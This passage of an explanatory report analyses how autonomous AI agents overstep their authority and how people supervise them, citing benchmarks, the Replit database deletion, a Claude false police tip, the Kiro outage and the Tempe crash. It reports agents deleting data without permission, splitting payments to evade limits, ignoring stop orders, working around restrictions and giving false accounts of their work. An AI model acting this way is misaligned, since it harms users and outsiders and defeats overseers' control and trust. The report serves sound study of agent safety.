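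One reason the assumption of a constant failure rate doesn't hold is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer who can identify the tasks in the first group can expect a success rate far above 50% on them. Rerunning the agent on tasks in the second group won't help.

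The other reason is that an agent can repair a mistake and carry on, whereas in Ord's model a failure ends the attempt. In its original paper, METR attributes the growth in horizons primarily to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use. The chance of failure then depends on how much feedback a task provides as well as its length. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a computer can evaluate, which probably makes mistakes easier to find than in most office work.

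### Overstepping during a completed task

Overstepping means taking actions during an authorised task that the user did not authorise. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could delete. The agent returns a good list, but it has already deleted some of the emails. They were only promotions, so she has lost nothing of value. The agent would pass a test of task completion, and it would also pass a test that measured only harm.

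Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to detect overstepping. They collected 44 real cases and developed them into 286 tasks in ten domains, including finance, healthcare and software. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completion, and which actions are unauthorised. The simulated environment does not block the unauthorised actions, but the agent can always complete the task without them. Most tasks also include pressure to overstep, either from the work itself or from a malicious instruction planted in the material the agent reads.

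They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations. Agents completed the task in 6,327 runs and overstepped in 1,209 of those (19.1%), so completing the task was not evidence that an agent had stayed within its instructions.

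Overall, agents overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%). Agents overstepped slightly less often when the unauthorised action would do direct harm (17.9% against 20.8%), but that difference could be due to chance.

The 19.2% rate is more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often a given deployment will go wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them, but this doesn't follow, because they built the tasks from known cases of overstepping. Most everyday requests are probably less likely to lead an agent to overstep. However, the benchmark may miss some overstepping, because it counts only the unauthorised actions listed for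 each task.

Agents consulted the simulated user before completing the task in about a third of runs, and they overstepped less often in those runs (14.0%) than in the others (21.6%). The odds of overstepping were still 40% lower after adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain. Asking may not have caused the whole difference, since agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see. The simulated user also answered whenever an agent asked and refused unauthorised proposals, whereas a busy employee might reply late and approve a proposal they should have refused.

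### When an agent loses a constraint

Long tasks, unlike most short ones, can produce more text than a language model can take in at once. The software around the model may then replace the earlier history with a summary. The summary naturally covers the goal, the work done and the work remaining, but it can easily leave out an instruction not to do something.

In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested five models in a simulated environment: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiniMax M2.7, GLM 5.3 Flash and a preview version of HY4. They independently varied whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether a summary had removed its constraints, and whether an unauthorised action was available. Every task was legitimate, and the agent always had an authorised way to proceed. A run counted as "loss of control" only if the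 agent's unauthorised action changed something in the environment.

The first experiment had 1,200 runs across six kinds of work, such as sorting email and releasing software. The table combines the runs with and without pressure, so each cell has 300 runs.

| | No unauthorised action available | Unauthorised action available |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints kept | 0% | 9% |
| Constraints removed | 0% | 55% |

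The zeros are unsurprising, since an agent cannot take an action that isn't available. The informative comparison is between 9% and 55%. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when constraints were missing and an unauthorised action was available.

Ying and colleagues then tested agents on ten new kinds of work under the riskiest combination of conditions. Agents overstepped in 62% of 250 runs, with rates from 30% for HY4 to 92% for MiniMax M2.7. The rate was 48% in a customer-refund task much like the shop's, where the unauthorised action was to transfer the money. When the researchers repeated all 250 runs with the constraints restored and everything else unchanged, no agent overstepped.

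A final comparison tested whether overstepping came from summarising itself or from the loss of constraints. In four of the ten kinds of work, agents never overstepped when the summary included their constraints, but did so in 87% of runs when it left them out. In one of these tasks, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a live service, then wait for the release owner's approval. One summary kept the goal and mentioned that an earlier version was available, but left out the need for approval. The agent then restored the earlier version without approval.

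These effects are large, and the paired design makes it hard to attribute them to anything except the missing constraints. But Ying and colleagues removed the constraints deliberately, so their results don't show how often summaries in commercial agents omit them. They also chose the four kinds of work in the final comparison because overstepping was common in them. Even when the constraints were kept, agents in the first experiment overstepped in 9% of the runs where they had the opportunity.

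An agent cannot follow an instruction it no longer has, so some of this overstepping is a fault in the software that manages the agent's memory. Ying and colleagues propose storing permissions, prohibitions and approval requirements separately from the task history, so that no summary can drop them. But the gap between 30% and 92% suggests that some models are much more likely than others to take a consequential action when nothing in their context forbids it.

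### A deleted database and a false police tip

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a company founder who was using the agent to build an application. A production database holds the live data a business depends on. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and he learned of the deletion only afterward. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's later admission that it had deleted the database "without permission" during the freeze.

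A language model can produce a plausible account of an earlier action even if the account is wrong, so we can't tell from that message why the agent deleted the data, or whether the freeze instruction was still in its context at the time. According to Lemkin, the agent also told him the data could not be restored, but he then restored it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly that the deletion should never have been possible. He said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones, and was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them. Separating the databases limits the damage an agent with broad permissions can do, and the planning mode would let users freeze changes without relying on the model to follow instructions.

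On October 9, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and the company's own work. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

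In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune and The Business Times, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". An agent's user may have no reason to look for effects on outsiders. Because the missing database was his own, Lemkin found out about it quickly, but nobody at Anthropic was waiting for a result from the police website.

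After its investigation, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like Replit's separation of databases, this removes the opportunity to overstep. That was the only condition that reduced the rate to zero throughout Ying and colleagues' first experiment. But it also makes the evaluations less like the work that people will give the agent.

### Whether newer models do better

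On tasks of a fixed length, newer models fail much less often. If the failure rate is constant within a task, a model with a one-hour horizon fails on about 29% of half-hour tasks, while a model with a 27-hour horizon fails on about 1.3%. But if a deployer lengthens tasks as fast as the horizon grows, the share that fail stays the same. Each failure also comes after more work, and possibly after more actions that someone must undo. METR has found very similar trends in the horizon at 50% and 80% success, and expects the same at higher levels, so reliability seems to be keeping pace with task length, at least on its benchmark.

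Results from ordinary work are less encouraging. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections based on METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. For the same models at 80% success, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected.

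Part of this gap may come from the comparison itself. Naam inferred the projected horizons from another index of AI capability, and acknowledges the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would shorten its 80% horizon considerably. But an independent test in November also found a shortfall. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

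There is less evidence on whether newer models overstep less. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, which Help Net Security reported in November 2026, overstepping fell steeply between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but the tests cover only one developer's models and one kind of overstepping. AuthorizationBench does not compare successive generations of a model. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how often a configuration completed tasks and how often it overstepped. However, three of the four models completed about 95% of tasks, so there was little variation in capability with which to detect a correlation.

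Greater capability may not reduce overstepping much, because an agent can correct a mistake only if it can tell that it has made one. Deleting a file without permission might not cause any test to fail, and may even help the agent finish. Longer tasks also give the agent more opportunities to overstep. If an agent oversteps in one action out of 1,000, independently each time, it will do so at least once in about 3% of tasks with 35 actions and 63% of tasks with 1,000. Zhang and colleagues limited each run to five minutes and left the effect of longer tasks to future work.

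## Access, connected systems and deployment complexity

An agent's access limits how far it can overstep. Access also accounts for much of the extra work of deploying an autonomous agent, because someone has to decide in advance what the agent may read, change and spend, and what should happen when it makes a mistake.

### What a deployer has to specify

An advisory system needs relatively little setup. If the shop's refund agent only drafted replies, the shop would need to decide which records the agent could read and test whether the drafts were good. The employee who sends the replies already has a login, a spending limit and a manager.

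Once the agent pays refunds itself, the shop must give it credentials and decide which accounts it can access. The shop also needs limits on each payment and on the day's total, a rule about what the agent remembers from one customer to the next, logs detailed enough to reconstruct a decision, and a way to reverse a bad payment. The payment provider and the courier can also change their software at any time, so a setup that passed its tests may not work a few months later.

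*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) turns such a list into a contract for each level of autonomy for agents that run computer networks and cloud services. The contract specifies the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must gather before acting, the checks it cannot bypass, its budget, the procedures for introducing and reversing a change, and the records it must leave. If a service slows down after a software update, an agent that only investigates needs to read logs and recent changes. One that may reverse the update also needs a policy check, a trial on a small part of the system, and a condition that automatically undoes the reversal if things get worse.

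Bilal and colleagues surveyed 185 records and found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations. Deployers therefore have the least evidence about the agents whose mistakes do the most damage. Some of the necessary products are also very new. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, previewed separate identities for agents, rule checks and dollar limits on model spending in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

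### Why nobody can test every sequence

An agent that can use any one of 10 tools at each step of a five-step task has 10^5, or 100,000, possible sequences of tools. With 20 tools there are 3.2 million, and with 10 tools and 10 steps there are 10 billion. These figures leave out the choices the agent makes when using each tool, such as how much to pay or which file to delete.

Running all 100,000 sequences once would take 69 days at one minute per test. Most of the sequences are pointless, such as looking up the same order five times, and a competent agent would never produce them. But testers don't know in advance which sequences the agent will produce, and a sequence that is safe with one customer's records may be harmful with another's. In practice, they run a sample of realistic tasks. If 300 runs produce no harmful failure, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about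 1%, at 95% confidence. This estimate assumes that real requests resemble the test requests.

A deployer can avoid much of this testing by building rules into the tools. Suppose only one of the 10 tools can move money. That tool appears in 40,951 of the 100,000 sequences, and a limit inside it applies to all of them. But the limit has to cover the right quantity, because a limit of $1,000 per payment does not stop an agent from making two payments of $1,000.

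### The same rules with and without tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested whether models would respect such a limit. They simulated a bank whose rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same prompts and rules in three set-ups. In the first, the models could only reply in text. In the second, they had a working transfer tool, and the environment recorded violations but let them go through. In the third, the environment blocked prohibited transfers.

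In each set-up, each model received five kinds of prompt, 50 of each, for 1,500 runs in total. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke the rules, either by giving advice that violated the policy (without tools) or by attempting or completing a prohibited transfer (with tools).

| Kind of prompt | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
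| Plain request | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed administrative authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

One prompt was a request for a $2,000 transfer as an internal correction. Without tools, the model refused and cited the limit, but with the tool, it said it would make two transactions and then made two transfers of $1,000.

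Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes unsafe behaviour, but their results better support the narrower claim that a model's refusals in conversation are poor evidence of what it will do with tools. A model that cannot transfer money has little to do except decline, so the experiment compares bad advice with bad actions. Mistral broke the rules in up to 18% of text-only runs, although the abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, and its rule-breaking rate for emergencies was the same with and without tools. Both models were well behind the best available in 2026, the only task was transferring funds, and the researchers designed the prompts as stress tests. A deployer can't take the 85% figure as a forecast, but should test an agent with its tools connected.

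The paper's second finding is weaker. On the arithmetic prompts, Llama attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%, and Yu and colleagues infer that guardrails were hiding about half of its unsafe behaviour. But the environment blocked violations in half of the runs with tools, so the exact halving may reflect only how the researchers divided the runs. Their advice to count blocked attempts as well as completed violations is still sensible, because the next deployment might not have the same block.

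### How access makes failures more severe

A deployer can restore an agent's files and memory to an earlier state, but cannot undo some of its actions, such as sending an email. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the restored agent may even repeat a payment. Ordinary payment software attaches an identifier to each request so that it can ignore duplicates. But a restored agent writes its request again from scratch, and the new version may not match the old identifier, so the software may not recognize it as a duplicate.

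Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs from several multi-agent systems. The model judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough to recover in only 35 of them, and that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Reversibility also depends on what surrounds the agent, since a recent backup can make deleting a database a nuisance rather than a disaster.

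Outsiders can also exploit an agent's access, because agents read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and a language model may follow instructions hidden in them. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a model without tools, which can be led to write something false or offensive, with an agent, which may run commands, send messages or move funds. If the agent has a lasting memory, a false statement stored during one task can influence later ones, so cleaning up after an attack includes checking the memory. For an attacker to steal private data this way, the agent must read the attacker's material, have access to the data, and be able to send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents that theft, even if the model remains just as easy to fool.

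Agents can also inherit permissions that a deployer meant for a person. An employee's account often gives access to far more than a task requires, and the employer relies on the employee's judgement not to use the rest.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an AWS service went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to it. Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and put its length at 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

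Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the outage affected one service, a cost-tracking tool for customers, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the outage. Amazon said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual changes. It also told journalists that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The Financial Times had reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

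In both accounts of the December outage, Kiro acted with permissions that were too broad, and the accounts differ more about blame than about the mechanism. Amazon is right that an engineer could have deleted the same environment by hand, but neither account shows whether an engineer would have chosen to. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, which guards against a bad decision by either the engineer or the tool.

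The argument resumed in March 2026 over a later series of incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that AI was not the cause.

### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He classified systems by complexity and coupling. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* defines a system as complex if its parts interact in unplanned and unexpected sequences, and as tightly coupled if events follow one another rapidly, leaving little room to intervene. In a system that is both, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the damage spreads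 before anyone understands it. Perrow called such accidents normal because we should expect them, even if they are rare.

Software agents fit the first half of the theory well. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A tester might have checked that the agent could send messages and edit accounts without thinking to test the two together.

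Coupling varies much more between deployments. Knight Capital's router was tightly coupled, since it could send thousands of orders while staff were still working out what was wrong. The refund agent is more loosely coupled, because its claims are mostly separate and one wrong payment does not cause the next. A deployer can loosen the coupling further by delaying payments for an hour or stopping the agent when its spending reaches a limit. Operators of Perrow's nuclear plants have less choice, because a reactor continues to produce heat after they shut it down. Little of the theory is needed to explain the Kiro outage, which involved broad permissions and a missing second approval, both familiar problems with known remedies.

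According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which applies Perrow's theory to AI, decentralising a system reduces coupling but increases complexity, while centralising it does the reverse. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this by comparing three ways of organising a group of agents across more than 29,000 runs, many with deliberately lost, delayed or damaged messages. Under these faults, groups with a flat layout completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for agents working in sequence and 3.2% for agents in a hierarchy. The flat layout did better mainly because later agents could still get the information they needed by another route. Switching to that layout rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to a different model rescued less than 5%.

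This supports Perrow's view that slack in a system prevents small faults from becoming large ones. But a second route helps most when the fault is a lost message. The experiment was not designed to find problems that extra routes might create, such as two agents acting on conflicting information. And because the researchers introduced the faults, the success rates don't measure how often such groups fail in ordinary use.

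### The reply from high-reliability research

Another group of researchers studied organisations that run hazardous systems with few major accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* summarises their conclusion that vigilant management and timely intervention can prevent accidents even in complex, tightly coupled systems. *It’s time to step it up* attributes these organisations' success partly to overlapping skills and responsibilities, diverse perspectives, and room to exchange information, test and train. Critics of Perrow also cite nuclear weapons systems, which count as highly complex and tightly coupled but have had very few accidents.

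Accident records can't easily settle this dispute. Perrow's theory sets no time by which an accident must happen, so a good safety record so far doesn't refute it. Organisations chosen for their good records can show that safety is possible, but not how often others could achieve it. For a deployer, Perrow's theory is more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting whether either will fail.

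Current agents seem to lack the vigilance that the high-reliability researchers describe. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. These figures don't measure how vigilant agents are overall, because agents may have caught their mistakes in the successful runs. But they suggest that a deployer should not rely on the agents alone to notice trouble. Someone outside the group, or an independent check, has to look for it, and the system has to run slowly enough for an intervention to help.

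### Failures between agents

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, writes that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, showed this in simulated companies staffed by agents, using ten different models. In one company, five service agents could each compensate a customer up to their own limit, and a separate cap applied to the customer's total compensation. The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs (78%). Each payment could be within the rules even when the total was not, as with the two transfers of $1,000.

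In another simulation, a specialist agent with access to restricted records answered requests from people who were not entitled to see all of those records. Restricted information reached an unauthorised person in 70 of 90 runs (78%). The specialist could have checked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did. A person benefited from an agent's permissions, which is roughly the reverse of the Kiro problem, where the agent received a person's permissions.

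Changing the permissions fixed nearly all of this. When each request carried the requester's own permissions, the agents made no unauthorised disclosures in 20 new runs and still answered every request. Across the five kinds of failure that Ma and colleagues studied, the targeted failure recurred in only 3 of 100 runs after repairs. However, they tested the repairs with just one model set-up, and their audits of the new runs produced 30 further findings. Before the repairs, no model was the safest on all five risks, so switching models would have been a less dependable solution.

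A damaged message between agents can also pass unnoticed. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 21% of failures produced no immediate sign, and the share rose to 76% when part of a message was missing. The agents often continued with the incomplete message, where a person might have asked for the rest.

Using several agents may not be worth these risks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a study of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, in which the improvement over a single agent was often minimal. About 42% of the failures came from poor specification and 37% from agents working at cross purposes. A deployer who can do the job with one agent avoids the second kind of failure.

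There are fewer options when the agents belong to different organisations. If the shop's refund agent negotiates with a courier's agent, the shop can't read the courier's logs or change its permissions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) warns that interactions like these can produce failures that no single organisation can control. Speed makes the problem worse, as in Microsoft's experiments with a simulated marketplace, where agents shared information rapidly and failures spread just as quickly.

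### Restricting access without adding supervision

A deployer can limit the harm from an agent without watching it more closely. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that an Amazon team uses to investigate faults in the service behind Kiro. Within 14 minutes of one alarm, the agent had ruled out competing explanations, written a diagnosis and recommended an action. An engineer then read the report and decided what to do. The agent investigates alone, so it has high autonomy during that work, but 96.9% of its tool calls only read information, and the team can require approval for the rest.

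This is the team's own account of an Amazon product, and it does not show how often the diagnoses are wrong. A wrong diagnosis may still mislead a tired engineer, but it can't take down a service by itself. Read access also carries risks. The disclosures in Ma and colleagues' simulation came from an agent reading restricted records and passing on the contents, and hidden instructions reach an agent through what it reads.

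The team gives up a faster repair. The service stays faulty until an engineer responds, and the small share of tool calls that change something may include the one that would end the outage. An intermediate option is to let the agent make only changes that are easy to reverse, such as restoring the previous version of the software, provided that nothing else depends on the new one.

The refund agent could work the same way if the shop let it issue store credit, which the shop can cancel, but left bank transfers to employees. The agent would need no more supervision than before to issue credit, and its mistakes would cost less. But if half of the 40,000 monthly claims still require a transfer, and each takes an employee 30 seconds, the transfers take about 167 hours of work a month. At $25 an hour, that costs about $4,200, slightly more than the $4,000 of expected harm in the earlier example.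 The restriction would be worthwhile only if it also protected the shop from rarer and larger losses, such as those from a fault that made the agent pay every claim overnight.

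## How people supervise autonomous systems and what they catch

Even after a deployer restricts an agent's access, people have to catch the failures that the restrictions don't prevent. They can approve each action before the agent takes it, monitor the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards. Many deployments combine these methods, as the shop does with its large and small refunds.

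### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

Someone who approves each of an agent's actions has to judge whether each proposal is right. The agent waits for an answer, so the approver can take as long as their other work permits. But they can catch only the mistakes visible in the proposal. If a request reads "refund $180, parcel damaged", an employee can't tell from this that the customer's photograph shows somebody else's parcel. Approval also fails when nearly every request is harmless and people start agreeing without reading.

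Someone who monitors an agent has to pick out a bad action from a stream of good ones, often with nothing to prompt them to look. They also have to be quick, because monitoring prevents harm only if:

**time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time until harm occurs**

Agents sometimes ignore an instruction to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. A switch that cuts off the agent's access works even when the model doesn't follow typed instructions.

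Someone who reviews finished work has to catch a mistake before the damage becomes permanent, which may take weeks for a wrong database entry but is immediate for a leaked password. Reviewers also rarely read everything. Suppose the refund agent settles 10,000 claims a week, and the supervisor reads 200 of them at random. If the agent gets 1% of claims wrong, she will find about two mistakes and miss about 98. A few months of these samples are enough to estimate the error rate, but if a new kind of fraud affects only ten claims in a week, she has an 82% chance of seeing none of them.

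Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 695 incidents involving deployed AI systems and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the deployer sets up the system, not just on the model. They distinguish cases in which nobody could intervene in time, where more attentive staff would not help, from those in which someone tried to intervene and failed.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

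In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why monitoring is hard, writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but then leave those operators with whatever they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails.

Operators lose the skills they need to take over from a machine when they don't use them. An experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may no longer be proficient, and a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong and the work is harder than normal. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't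 have that much time.

Operators lose attention much faster than they lose skill. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

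If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person has little basis for deciding which of its decisions to reject. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". She also notes the irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies and doesn't estimate how much attention or skill people lose. Some of the problem is easier to solve for software agents. She recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, as it is for the refund agent. But the difficulty has lasted. A 2017 retrospective is titled *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

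### Automation bias and the danger of partial autonomy

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking it independently. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system hasn't flagged it. Automation complacency is the related loss of attention that comes from monitoring a system that usually works. Wang, Zhu and colleagues summarise research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without proper scrutiny.

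Supervisors have reasons besides laziness to approve an agent's work without checking it. If the agent is right 999 times in 1,000, a supervisor who approves everything will be right just as often and will finish much sooner. Careful checking brings no visible reward for weeks at a time.

Partial autonomy may be riskier than either extreme. People who do a task themselves stay practised and mostly attentive. When a system has no supervisor, its designers know they must build in other protections. With partial autonomy, the designers may leave out a protection because a person is watching, while that person stops watching closely because the system seems to work. Suppose a system fails in 1% of cases and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures, leaving one uncaught failure per 1,000 cases. If an improved version fails in 0.2% of cases but its bored supervisor catches 10% of the failures,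 uncaught failures rise to 1.8 per 1,000 cases.

Improving a system makes it more dangerous only if its supervisor's attention falls faster than its failure rate. If the improved system failed in 0.05% of cases, it would be safer than the original even if its supervisor caught none of the failures.

### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The table follows the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

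| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, then suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins planning a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
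| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber relied on the operator to recognise the danger during that second, but the car did not alert her. When the second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

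The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of what they were doing.

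In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to naming the operator as the probable cause of the fatal crash. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Green argues that so many uneventful trips made her loss of vigilance inevitable. "Inevitable" is probably too strong, since she was watching television, but Green is right that Uber should have expected attention to lapse. Telling operators to stay alert was not adequate protection against a failure that could kill someone.

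The crash closely fits the argument about partial autonomy. The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which worked when a person drove but switched off when Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In a simulation by Volvo, its braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. A human driver in the same car would have had an automatic backup that Uber's operator lacked.

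The Tempe crash is limited evidence about human supervision in general. Like Knight Capital's loss, it was a single disaster, and the NTSB's report does not give the number of collisions Uber's operators prevented, so we can't calculate how often they caught the system's mistakes. Earlier in the same trip, the operator took control three seconds after an alert, so her later failure is evidence about watching without a prompt rather than about every handover. The car was also an unfinished test vehicle with serious design flaws, and Uber fixed several of them without giving up autonomous driving. It brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, made Volvo's warning and braking systems available during autonomous driving, and changed its software to keep each object's tracking history.

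### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise software agents. It covered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the interface other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models. Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full automatic approval.

People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (the work Claude does before it stops), while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

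Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approval to active monitoring. This is plausible because someone who can reject each proposal has less need to interrupt. Anthropic also acknowledges other explanations: experienced users may take on harder tasks, and users gradually changing the default setting may account for some of the rise in automatic approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses how small the increase in interruptions was. Even experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

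The interruption rate is also a poor measure of how many dangerous actions people catch. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps with attention, because users know to look when Claude asks a question. But 35% of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

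Claude's median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. However, these success rates don't account for whether Claude overstepped.

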